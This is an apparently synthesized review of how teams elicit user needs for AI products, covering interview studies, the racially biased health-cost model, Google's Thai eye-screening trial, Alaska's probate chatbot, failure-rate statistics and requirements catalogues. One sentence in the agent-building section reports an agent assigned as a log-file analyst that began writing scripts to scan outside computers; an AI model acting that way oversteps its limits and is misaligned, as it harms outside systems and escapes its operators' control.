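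These accounts of designers waiting for a model all predate ChatGPT. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most of them built products on existing language models rather than training their own. The products included a speech system for health care, a legal research tool and voice assistants for cars. The interviews were about how teams evaluate such products, but many of these teams also work out what they want during evaluation.

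The biggest change is that nobody has to wait to see how the model behaves. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying out prompts and judging informally whether the answers felt right. One deliberately showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and think about what protections to build. Seventeen collected user feedback at some stage, and some of it would have been hard to predict. In tests of a car's voice interface, the model sometimes did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff considered this a bug, but it delighted the user. A chatbot for training support seemed fine to its developers until they gave it to a young Black woman, who found it patronising.

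Cannavale and colleagues heard similar accounts from people who build agents. One consultant's team produces a first version while the client is still describing the problem. The prompt (the written instructions to the model) often replaces a separate requirements document. Teams then discover further requirements when their agents fail. One team reviewed its agent's mistakes and added a requirement that it not sound confident without grounds, and the product manager delayed the release. Another agent, told to act as an analyst of log files, took the role too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside computers, so its developer proposed rewriting the instructions completely.

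An early prototype therefore helps teams find questions that nobody had thought to write down, but only where somebody sees the agent fail. If only the developers and the client try it, they may never notice that it misunderstands second-language speakers or that its output is useless to a blind person. A written list of questions still helps here, because the team can use it to identify people who are missing from the test. Not every project needs to discover its requirements through a prototype. One participant worked on a small, clearly defined agent for which a simple specification, written at the start, proved about right.

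The division of labour has probably loosened as well, though the evidence is thinner. *Prototyping with Prompts* (2024) reports on 13 sessions in which a designer, an engineer and a product manager worked together on a set problem. All three roles contributed to the instructions, the examples and the evaluation. However, the researchers had put the three in one room, so the sessions show that such collaboration is possible, not that companies arrange it. The researchers also found that teams could fit a design too closely to the examples they were using. *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) cites earlier research in which designers build prototypes in code while engineers draft text and layouts. Designers who work this way should be less likely to see the model for the first time when it is finished.

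Agreeing on what to measure is still as hard as it was at CarCorp. A participant in the study by van der Maden and colleagues, who worked on case-management software, called a meeting to settle what the team meant by evaluation. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, and the AI engineers meant something quite different. They agreed on "groundedness", which is whether the customer's own documents support an answer. The product managers could understand this measure, and it was the one that the others "were rejecting the least". When the participant asked what the team would do if the product scored only 0.5, nobody wanted to answer. Groundedness is worth measuring, but a fully grounded answer can still be useless to the person who asked, much as a credit score above 500 was little guide to whether a loan would suit the borrower.

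Incentives seem to have changed least. A designer of voice systems for vehicles said that early projects compete for internal funding, and that user-centred evaluation matters at this stage only if it helps to win that funding. Proper user studies come later, if at all. Another participant tried to be present when colleagues first conceived a product, because the alternative was "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". A third said that when an evaluation finds problems late in development, the team releases the product anyway, promises to deal with the problems afterwards and never does. An impressive early demonstration could make this worse by giving managers a reason to approve a product before anyone has spoken to its users, although neither interview study tested this.

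A newer obstacle is that a team can get clear feedback from users early and still not know how to act on it. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning the results of an evaluation into improvements. When the young woman called the chatbot patronising, the developers accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the tone of the prompt, the length of the answers or the whole course of the conversation. In other products, the fault might lie in the model itself, which belongs to another company, or in the part that looks up documents.

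Whether anyone must act on the answer also depends on who makes the final decision. In the interviews by Cannavale and colleagues, this was usually the client or management, who looked at the test results and decided whether an agent was good enough. The researchers then showed their findings to some of the participants, who added that compliance rules such as the EU's AI Act are often the final authority and can block or change a requirement before the team has tested anything.

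## Failed projects and what their early plans missed

Interviews can explain why a team puts off questions about its users, but showing the effects of that delay requires a project where something went wrong and someone worked out why. Researchers and journalists have documented three such projects in enough detail to trace the problems back to planning: an American health-risk model, an eye-screening system in Thailand and a court chatbot in Alaska. None failed outright. The health model was widely used, the screening system later did well in a trial, and the chatbot opened to the public about a year late.

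### A health model that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product, using its risk scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score in the top 3% put a patient forward for the programme automatically, and one in the top 45% prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

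The product was meant to find people with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable substitute because sicker people cost more on average and insurance claims already contain the figures, but it also depends on whether a sick person gets care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including trouble getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

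A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

An ordinary check of the model's accuracy would have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same healthcare costs, so the model was fair by that measure. It also did not use race as an input. To test whether the choice of target caused the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, then examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

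| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of the three models did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others, and a team could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the group that would get help was nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

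The paper also uses a simulation to estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold are equally ill. It uses patients' actual health in the year the model is meant to predict, which no developer could have known in advance, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a different plan could have achieved.

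The early plan left out the question of whether patients with equal needs cost equal amounts. Asking it would very probably have exposed the problem, because researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spend less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. The manufacturer also had the data to check. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new prediction target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%.

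The answer might not have changed the plan. A manager could have listened to the objection and still kept cost as the target, because the programme was partly supposed to save money and predicting cost was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Doctors could correct the selection later, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

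### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's model recognised signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

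For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to observe and interview nurses who used Google's model. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph too poor to judge safely. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their pictures. Patients whose pictures were rejected were told to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to upload each picture, and the internet was slow in several clinics. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

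The plan omitted two questions, or at least had no good answer to them: what kind of photographs can nurses take in these rooms, and what happens to a patient whose photograph the model can't read? The first is a version of the question about the user's environment that Wolters drew from the ISO standard in 2015. Visiting a few clinics would have revealed the lighting and the slow connections. Nurses were already emailing pictures to specialists, so Google could also have run the model on a few hundred of those pictures to estimate how many it would reject.

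In the interviews, several nurses said they were frustrated that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they hoped to use the model's results as support. "They don't believe us," one said. This need had little to do with speed or accuracy, and a nurse could have explained it to Google before any model was trained.

The problems in the clinics did not end the project. The researchers were there as part of a trial, before any wide release, and the team changed the procedure in response. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review unreadable pictures alongside the patient's records, so patients were no longer automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then reported on 7,651 patients screened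 at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had a recall of 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same pictures. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later put the number of patients screened worldwide at over 200,000.

Google studied the clinics late by the standards of user-centred design, but early enough to fix some of what it found. The delay led to wasted journeys and frustrated nurses during the trial. Google did not have to start again, because changing the referral rule was much easier than building a new model. In the American case, changing the procedure would have helped much less, because the scores ranked patients by the wrong thing.

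### A chatbot for bereaved people in Alaska

When somebody dies in Alaska, relatives may have to go through probate, the court process for passing on the dead person's property. The state's court system wanted a chatbot built on a language model to guide people through the forms and procedures. Perlo (2026), in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, reported for NBC News that made-up answers and unexpected results had repeatedly delayed the project. The chatbot, called AVA, was supposed to take three months but took more than 15, and it opened in January 2026.

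The court had hoped AVA could do what the human facilitators at its self-help centre do. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* recounts that the project's leaders scaled this goal back before the launch. AVA now provides general information about probate, identifies useful forms and links each answer to the court's web pages. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page warns users that AVA may make mistakes.

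An early plan should have settled how often AVA could be wrong before it did grieving families more harm than good. Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions* quotes an interview in which Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said "we need to be 100% accurate" and that this was very difficult with the technology. Her requirement resembles that of the project manager who wanted no false positives. Had the team written down a tolerable error rate in the first week and tested an off-the-shelf model against it, a three-month schedule would probably have looked unrealistic, and the team might have chosen the more modest product from the start.

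This case is weaker evidence than the other two because no researcher has examined the project's early discussions. The court may have known from the beginning how accurate AVA had to be but overestimated the technology, which would be a mistake about feasibility rather than users' needs. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, attributed the extra time to the care needed to get it right, and spending a year checking legal information is arguably part of a court's job.

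User testing also produced a requirement that the team had not expected. The people who tried AVA were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss, so the team removed most of the chatbot's condolences. An interviewer might have learned this without a chatbot, but only by thinking to ask about sympathy.

The team checked AVA's accuracy by grading its answers to 91 questions, then cut the list to 15 for continued checks, according to Court Leader (2026), which interviewed the court's leaders. A test like this measures how well a chatbot answers the questions its makers thought of, but users may ask different ones or leave out details that matter. In an experiment described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy when tested on their own, but with less than 35% when volunteers used them. The volunteers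 did worse than people using a Google search because of how they prompted the chatbots. As in Thailand, the model's accuracy in the lab poorly predicted how well people would do with it.

### What practitioners blame

Three cases can't show how often projects go wrong in this way. The best-known attempt to collect causes more broadly is RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published by the American research organisation in 2024. The researchers interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and academia, each with at least five years' experience of building AI models. They identified five causes, in this order:

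1. People in the business misunderstand, or fail to communicate, what problem the AI should solve.
2. The organisation lacks the data to train a good model.
3. The team cares more about using the latest technology than about solving a problem.
4. The organisation has too little infrastructure to manage data and put models into use.
5. The problem is too hard for current AI.

The first cause was the most common. For example, a leader might ask for a model that recommends a price when the company wants to know which price brings the greatest profit. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) reports that 84% of RAND's industry interviewees named leadership-driven failures as the primary cause.

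That figure supports the view that projects go wrong early, but it does not measure how often they neglected users. "Driven by leadership" covers more than a misunderstood purpose, since a leader can also ruin a project by giving it too little time. The misunderstood problem is also usually a business problem rather than a user's. All the interviewees build models, and managers or users might have blamed the engineers instead.

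For a newer study, Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent October 2019 to December 2023 among software developers at a multinational fashion company and followed several AI projects, so they did not have to rely on one side's recollections. In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Karunakaran places the trouble in the "very early stages of interaction" between developers and other employees. This agrees with RAND's first cause and with the interview studies of how designers and engineers work together, though it comes from a single company.

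### Where the 80% and 95% come from

RAND's researchers interviewed people about why AI projects fail and did not count how many do. Writers often credit RAND with the figure that 80% of AI projects fail, and TechSpot reported it as coming from RAND's study. RAND's own newsletter attributes the figure to "some estimates", which also put the failure rate at twice that of other IT projects.

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) give the more recent figure of 95% in *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA at MIT. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They state in their summary that 95% of organisations get "zero return" from generative AI.

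The claim that 95% of organisations get zero return is based on a figure for tools built for a specific task, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never investigated one. Among those that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%. For general chatbots, 40% of organisations reported successful implementation, which is hard to reconcile with zero return for 95%.

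The report also defines "success" in two ways. The definition next to the chart requires that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, while the one in the appendix requires that the organisation had moved beyond a pilot and had measurable performance indicators. Under either definition, a tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day could count as a failure if nobody remarked on or measured the saving.

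Challapally and colleagues took the percentages from interviews, not company records, and do not give the sample size for each. If the 5% figure is out of all 52 organisations, it represents two or three of them. The report lists many of its limitations, including that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties may be unusual. It also recommends NANDA, the project's own system for connecting AI agents, as part of the remedy.

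Even if the number were sound, it would be little help in judging whether teams had overlooked user needs. The published interview questions cover budgets, suppliers, pilots and how well tools fit people's work, but none is about whether anybody consulted users before building or buying the tool. Respondents rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent barrier. This could mean that the tools did not meet a need, or just that people dislike change.

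In one account, a corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, but the lawyer kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because the tool produced rigid summaries that were hard to adjust. If the firm had talked briefly with its lawyers before buying the tool, it might have learned how much they wanted to adjust the output.

Failure rates of this kind also exclude harm done by commercially successful products. The American health-risk model sold widely and predicted cost well, so a survey of return on investment would have counted it as a success, even though it failed to identify many of the patients who most needed help.

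### Hindsight and the projects nobody investigates

A question that looks obvious after a project fails was, beforehand, one of hundreds that the team might have asked, most of which would have led nowhere. A fairer test is whether a general question, written before anyone knew the outcome, would have pointed to the problem. In the Thai case it would have, because designers had long been advised to study the environment in which people would use a product. The same is probably true of the American case, since the research on unequal spending was already old. A team in Alaska could have asked what error rate was acceptable, but no standard list of questions would obviously have led it to ask about condolences.

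Selection bias is harder to deal with. Suppose that 160 out of 200 projects never ask who their users are and 40 do, and that a quarter of each group fail. An investigator who studies only the 50 failures will find that 40 of them, or 80%, skipped the question. Skipping it will look like the main cause of failure, although in this invented example it made no difference. To find out whether asking matters, the investigator would also need to look at the 150 projects that succeeded, including the 120 that skipped the question.

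Investigators also don't see a fair sample of the failures. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) points out that people avoid talking about failure because it makes them uncomfortable. Companies also rarely let outsiders examine their products. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source only because they had the model's inputs, scores and target, which they describe as a rare opportunity. The problems in the Thai clinics are known because Google sent researchers to look for them and published what they found. A less careful company might have had worse problems and never heard about them. The well-documented cases may therefore come disproportionately from organisations that examine their systems more closely than most.

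*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) offers a partial comparison. It surveyed practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had abandoned and projects that continued although the practitioner thought they should have stopped, so it includes cases that never became public failures. It also treats abandonment as a decision made for reasons, which is useful because dropping a bad idea early can be a sign of good planning. But both groups consist of projects that somebody had reason to stop, so the comparison still lacks ordinary successes.

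Of the three cases, the health-risk model is the least affected by these problems. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of a different early decision by changing the target, keeping the rest of the training the same and measuring the difference. Their result shows that the choice of target mattered in that product, but not how many other teams chose a convenient target and, through luck or good judgement, did no harm.

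## Can needs be settled before a model exists? The theoretical arguments

Teams that postpone questions about their users can argue either that nobody can answer such questions before a model exists, or that late answers do little harm because software is easy to change. The second argument has become more plausible now that AI tools can turn a written description into a working prototype.

### What a team cannot know in advance

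A trained model's behaviour depends on its data, so a team building a transcription service can't say how well it will cope with a strong accent until it has a model to try. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz, in *Addressing Challenges in AI-based Systems Development*, list 16 challenges that earlier research had reported in requirements work on AI, and several are forms of this problem. Often nobody can define the right output for every input, and some errors are unavoidable. Even a team with a clear goal can't tell how many rounds of experiments reaching it will take. Customers often misunderstand what AI can do, so they struggle to say what they expect of it.

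In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) attribute designers' struggles with AI to two causes, drawing on earlier research and their own experience of designing and teaching. The first, capability uncertainty, means not knowing what a system will be able to do, or how well. It is greatest when a team is still collecting ideas, partly because the team could choose something that no existing system does, and it shrinks once a working system exists. The second, output complexity, concerns how many different things the system might produce. A designer can sketch what happens when a face detector finds a face and when it doesn't, but not every answer a voice assistant might give.

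Yang and colleagues sort AI systems into four levels of difficulty. A Level 1 system learns from a fixed dataset and gives one of a few outputs, like the face detector. A Level 4 system keeps learning from its users after release and produces open-ended outputs, like a search engine or a tool that drafts email replies. Yang and colleagues see no special design problems at Level 1, where a few hand-written rules can stand in for the model while designers try out an interface. These rules don't work as a stand-in at Level 4, where the system's performance changes as people use it. *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026) points out that designers then have to think about how the system will develop over time as well as how it behaves at release.

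Uncertainty therefore excuses a late start on user needs more for some products than for others. The American health-risk model and the Thai eye-screening system both look like Level 1 systems, since each learned from existing data and returned a score or a grade. If Yang and colleagues are right, the nature of AI is a poor excuse for what the plans for those two systems missed. It is a better excuse in the case of the Alaskan court's chatbot, because the chatbot could produce any text.

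The levels describe how hard a system is to sketch and test, not how hard it is to agree on what the system should do. Yang and colleagues also put hate-speech detection at Level 1. It has few possible outputs, but people disagree strongly about what counts as hate speech. The dissertation *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020) uses the same framework and puts a system that helps doctors make life-and-death treatment decisions at Level 1 too.

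Both causes remain with general-purpose language models. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* that people involved in generative AI products often have unrealistic expectations of them, and that output complexity has grown because the output can be any text or image.

### What it can state anyway

A team doesn't need a model to say what a product is for, whom it will affect and which errors would be unacceptable. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz give this reply some support. They looked for steps in a standard requirements process where AI projects need something extra. They found nothing to add to the step that identifies the underlying need, because the problem is still so abstract at that point. They developed their process by brainstorming and did not report a trial of it, so this is a considered opinion rather than a finding.

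Before it had collected any recordings, the transcription team could write that the service should help journalists quote people accurately, that it also affects interviewees who will never open it, and that it must not present a sentence nobody spoke as a quotation. It could not write how often a model would make that error, because that depends on the model. But the error rate that users can tolerate depends on them and their work, so the Alaskan court could have set a tolerable rate before it had a chatbot.

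Early statements like these will be incomplete. When researchers tried requirements catalogues on real projects, some requirements emerged only after training. At CarCorp, the car-loan company, the people at risk changed when the team changed its prediction target. A team with a written list of the people its product affects would at least have noticed that the list needed revising.

Users also have trouble judging a product they have never seen, but a team can show them something without building a model. In a "Wizard of Oz" study, a person plays the part of the software. Liang and colleagues had 20 people ask an agent, through a chat window, to book holiday rentals and buy things online, while a researcher wrote the agent's replies. The six tasks included ambiguous requests, errors and high-risk steps, and participants said afterwards what they had found difficult and which features they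 wanted. A team can use this method to see how people react to mistakes before a model exists, but only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Liang and colleagues knew what to look for because they had first reviewed eleven existing agents.

Sometimes the law leaves a team little choice but to settle some requirements early. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz point out that under European data protection rules, people consent to particular uses of their personal data. A developer who relies on consent therefore has to know which data the model will need before starting work, even if everything else is uncertain.

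### The claim that late changes cost far more

The defence that late answers cost little contradicts one of the most widely believed rules in software engineering, that a requirements error becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the rule to Barry Boehm, who reported the effect in 1976 and again in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm's curve, based on large 1970s systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, showed costs rising about a hundredfold before delivery. For small projects, Boehm's data suggested a flatter curve.

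Some of the later support is weak. A 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used real project data. The others included fictitious examples and a pen-and-paper exercise. Menzies and colleagues found several more studies of real projects elsewhere, but usually could not get the underlying figures. Some of these studies reported a steep rise and others hardly any.

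They then tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers had logged the time they spent on each task and the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The results below are for errors introduced during requirements work.

| Where the team removed the error | Median time (minutes) | 90th percentile (minutes) |
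|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Test of a single unit | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The times roughly doubled or tripled in the last two tests, but they varied so much from one error to the next that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase in any phase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit tests, compared with 8 in a requirements review. Menzies and colleagues conclude that delayed fixes do not generally take longer. However, they were looking for a very large rise. Their data are strong evidence against a hundredfold increase before delivery, but are compatible with a doubling.

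*Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (Shape of Code, 2021), a later analysis of a single safety-critical project, also found a modest rise in the time needed to fix defects found later. It plots about 7,000 defects and fits a curve in which the time to fix one grows with the square root of the number of phases it goes undetected, so an error found four phases late takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase late. The post adds that finding errors early also costs something, and that people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try running software.

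Some features of the 171 projects may have kept the cost of late fixes low. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews and inspections, and teams removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Most projects were small, and at least half lasted no more than about two months. The data also exclude fixes made after delivery. In an earlier series of workshops, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that fixing an error in a large project cost more than a hundred times as much after delivery as early on, though again without publishing the data.

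A more serious limitation for the question of user needs is what the developers counted as an error. An error that takes 13 minutes to fix is probably an ambiguous sentence or a missing field. A team that finds out after six months that nobody needs its product is more likely to cancel the project or start another one than to log a defect. So the study shows that teams can usually correct a badly written requirement quickly before delivery, but it reveals little about the consequences of misunderstanding the users.

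### What has to be replaced in an AI product

Menzies and colleagues don't list AI among their application areas, and one of their explanations for the missing effect is tools that make code easier to reorganise. Such tools don't help a team replace its data. Menzies and colleagues accept that bad early decisions about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse, and in an AI product the choice of dataset and prediction target can be a decision of this kind. Jabłoński and Jarzębowicz also describe a danger that engineers call "changing anything changes everything", in which updating one component disrupts others that depend on it.

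The known cases suggest that the cost of late changes varies widely. The team in the Thai clinics changed a referral rule and kept its model. The American health model had to be retrained with a different target, but the medical records already existed. A transcription team that had trained its model only on newsreaders would have to find other speakers, get their consent, record them, transcribe the recordings by hand, and retrain and retest the model. If the team had used somebody else's language model, it might only have to rewrite an instruction, though it should then retest the product. None of these studies measured the cost of late changes across AI projects, and a single multiplier for all projects would be as misleading as Boehm's curve has been for ordinary software.

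### When asking early pays

Instead of relying on a general rule, a team can estimate the costs for its own project. Let E be the cost of early elicitation, such as two weeks of interviews, and p the chance that it finds a problem which the team would otherwise discover late. Let L be the cost of repairing the problem late and C the cost of dealing with it early. A team that doesn't ask can expect to pay pL on average, while a team that asks can expect to pay E + pC. Asking early is therefore cheaper when

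E < p(L − C)

Suppose p is 0.2, a late repair takes 100 days of work and an early one takes 20. The expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 20) = 16 days, so interviews that take eight days are worth doing. If quick prototyping cuts the late repair to 50 days, the gain falls to 0.2 × (50 − 20) = 6 days, and the same interviews take more time than they save.

The invented numbers matter less than how the terms depend on each other. Quick prototyping can also reduce E. If the team can learn as much in three days by showing people a rough version, asking early is worthwhile again, even with a gain of only six days. Prototyping may also raise p, which depends on both whether there is a problem and whether users can point it out. Users can do that more easily when they have something to look at. Coding tools reduce L mainly where the repair consists of code. They do little for a team that needs new recordings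 or has to regain the trust of nurses.

Nobody knows p in advance, but a team can work out how high it must be for asking early to be worthwhile. With eight days of interviews and the original repair estimates, asking early breaks even at a 10% chance of finding a problem. With the smaller estimate for late repair, it breaks even at about 27%.

This calculation includes only the team's own time. Suppose a problem found late also makes 300 patients lose half a day each before anyone fixes it, which adds 150 days. The gain from asking early is then 0.2 × (50 + 150 − 20) = 36 days for everyone combined, but the team still sees a gain of six and skips the interviews. If the team expects never to repair the problem, its L is zero and its gain becomes 0.2 × (0 − 20) = −4 days. By that reckoning, the team is better off not knowing about the problem, even if the interviews took no time.

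The American health model may be an example, since the patients it passed over bore the harm. A regulator or a demanding customer can make such harm matter to the team, for example by refusing a product if nobody has checked its error rates for different groups. Without such pressure, a team can follow the rule correctly and still ask too little.

### The case for building first

A team building a product on an existing language model can spend an afternoon testing the model and become less uncertain about what it can do. *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025) explains that designers once needed specialist skills and considerable time to try out even basic AI functions, but can now write a prompt. *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (2026) reports on teachers and experts who used vibe coding, in which an AI tool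 writes software from a person's descriptions. Many tried the tool on a small piece of the task before asking for the whole. One checked whether it knew the Grade 5 mathematics curriculum and could write teaching material by itself. Such trials directly address the problem that Yang and colleagues described, at least for abilities that a small trial can reveal.

*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the argument further, arguing that a developer can turn a short statement of what a user wants into a prototype, try it, and refine the requirements. Each round takes minutes, compared with weeks for an agile cycle. Several of the 22 designers, engineers and managers interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* in May and June 2025 already worked this way. They skipped polished drawings and went straight to interactive prototypes to see whether the steps made sense.

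In the survey's description, however, the developer tries the prototype, not a user. Teams that build first also still need to plan. People interviewed for *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* often began by setting out goals and users' difficulties, because a vague request produced something too generic to be useful. One compared this to asking for a glass of water and getting something the right shape but made of bricks. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems with AI tools, found that the tools produced prototypes quickly, but much of the effort then shifted to stating constraints and checking results. Vague prompts often led to code that worked in isolation but left out parts the whole system needed.

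Managers and clients have long mistaken polished prototypes for finished products. According to *Lost in Code Generation* (2025), AI tools make this mistake easier, because the prototype now both looks finished and works, and its maker may not be an expert. Under the rule, a late repair is easy only if the team is still willing to make it.

### How a first prototype can narrow the choice

Once people see an interface, they tend to comment on that interface. A user asked to react to a chatbot, for example, may suggest a friendlier tone and never mention that a printed form would have been more useful. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes this tendency as reducing an open design problem to the smaller task of responding to what is on the screen. That paper and *FocusGen* (2026) cite what appears to be the same experiment, in which designers who used AI-generated images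 came up with fewer and less varied ideas than other designers.

*Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. In August 2025, 24 designers and product managers at one large software company explored ideas for two apps, one for stress at work and one for parents planning weekends. Each participant spent 20 minutes with each of two tools. Google's Stitch turned a written prompt directly into polished screens. MindSpan, which the researchers had built, first asked for the context, user, goal and tasks, then offered alternative answers to questions such as what role the app should play, and only then drew rough screens.

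Nobody using Stitch started again with a new prompt to pursue a different design, and people mostly adjusted details such as fonts and colours. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for being able to explore a wide range of directions was 2 for Stitch and 4.5 for MindSpan. Ten participants said that seeing alternatives first had challenged their assumptions. One said that Stitch only "talked back to me what I was thinking".

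The experiment can't show that the prototype alone caused this. The tools differed in several ways, 20 minutes is a short time to abandon a design, and when three participants asked Stitch for larger changes, it ignored the request or failed. Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether the resulting designs were better. But the finding fits what some people reported in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, where one said a decent first draft "feels good enough to move on".

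Nineteen of the 24 participants found starting with an open prompt more appealing, and ten had difficulty with MindSpan's early questions or did not feel ready for them. Answering them on the form took about a third of the session. One product manager did not want to think about such things "before visualizing something", which is close to the argument that needs can't be settled in advance. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the alternatives rather than the form, since ratings of the two ways of entering information did not differ significantly.

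This suggests a compromise in which a team briefly writes down the purpose and the unacceptable errors, then builds several different rough versions instead of one polished one. Some participants proposed something similar, starting from one tangible design and then generating variations on it, but Chen and colleagues did not test the idea. Neither tool put anyone in contact with a parent or a stressed office worker, though one designer said that MindSpan's questions were "the things I will think about before interviewing users".

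## Requirements catalogues tried on real projects

A requirements catalogue lists questions that help a team write down its purpose and its unacceptable errors before building anything. One of the most detailed catalogues for human-centred aspects is part of RE4HCAI, a framework that Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023) presented in *Requirements Engineering Framework for Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Software Systems*. Researchers have tried RE4HCAI on three real projects and a similar catalogue, PerSpecML, on four. They did not follow a product from the first answers to its use in any of the seven projects.

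### Six areas of questions

The catalogue draws on the same company guidelines and research papers as Ahmad and colleagues' survey of 29 people. They used the survey to check whether the catalogue's six areas belong in requirements work. Five of the areas come from Google's guidebook, and Ahmad and colleagues added the sixth, model needs.

Ahmad and colleagues also drew on the Machine Learning Canvas, Louis Dorard's template for describing how a model's predictions will become valuable to users. It has spaces for the problem, the data, the choice of model, how to evaluate it and how to monitor it after release. In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) say the canvas is probably the most widespread way of documenting systems that use machine learning, but warn that such a simple template can miss important details.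 Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that it is mostly technical, but included it because it covers business needs and data sources and helps people in different roles work together.

The table gives a few of the catalogue's questions in shortened form, with invented answers for the transcription service.

| Area | Some of the questions | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| User needs | Who are the users? How would a false positive or a false negative affect them? | Journalists, who may print a misquotation if an error goes unmarked |
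| Model needs | Does accuracy matter more than being able to explain the results? Will the model learn from users after release? | Accuracy matters more, and the model will change only with updates |
| Data needs | Where does the data come from, and who is missing from it? | Broadcasts, with few second-language speakers |
| Feedback and user control | How can users give feedback, refuse to give it or take over? | Users can correct any word and ignore requests for ratings |
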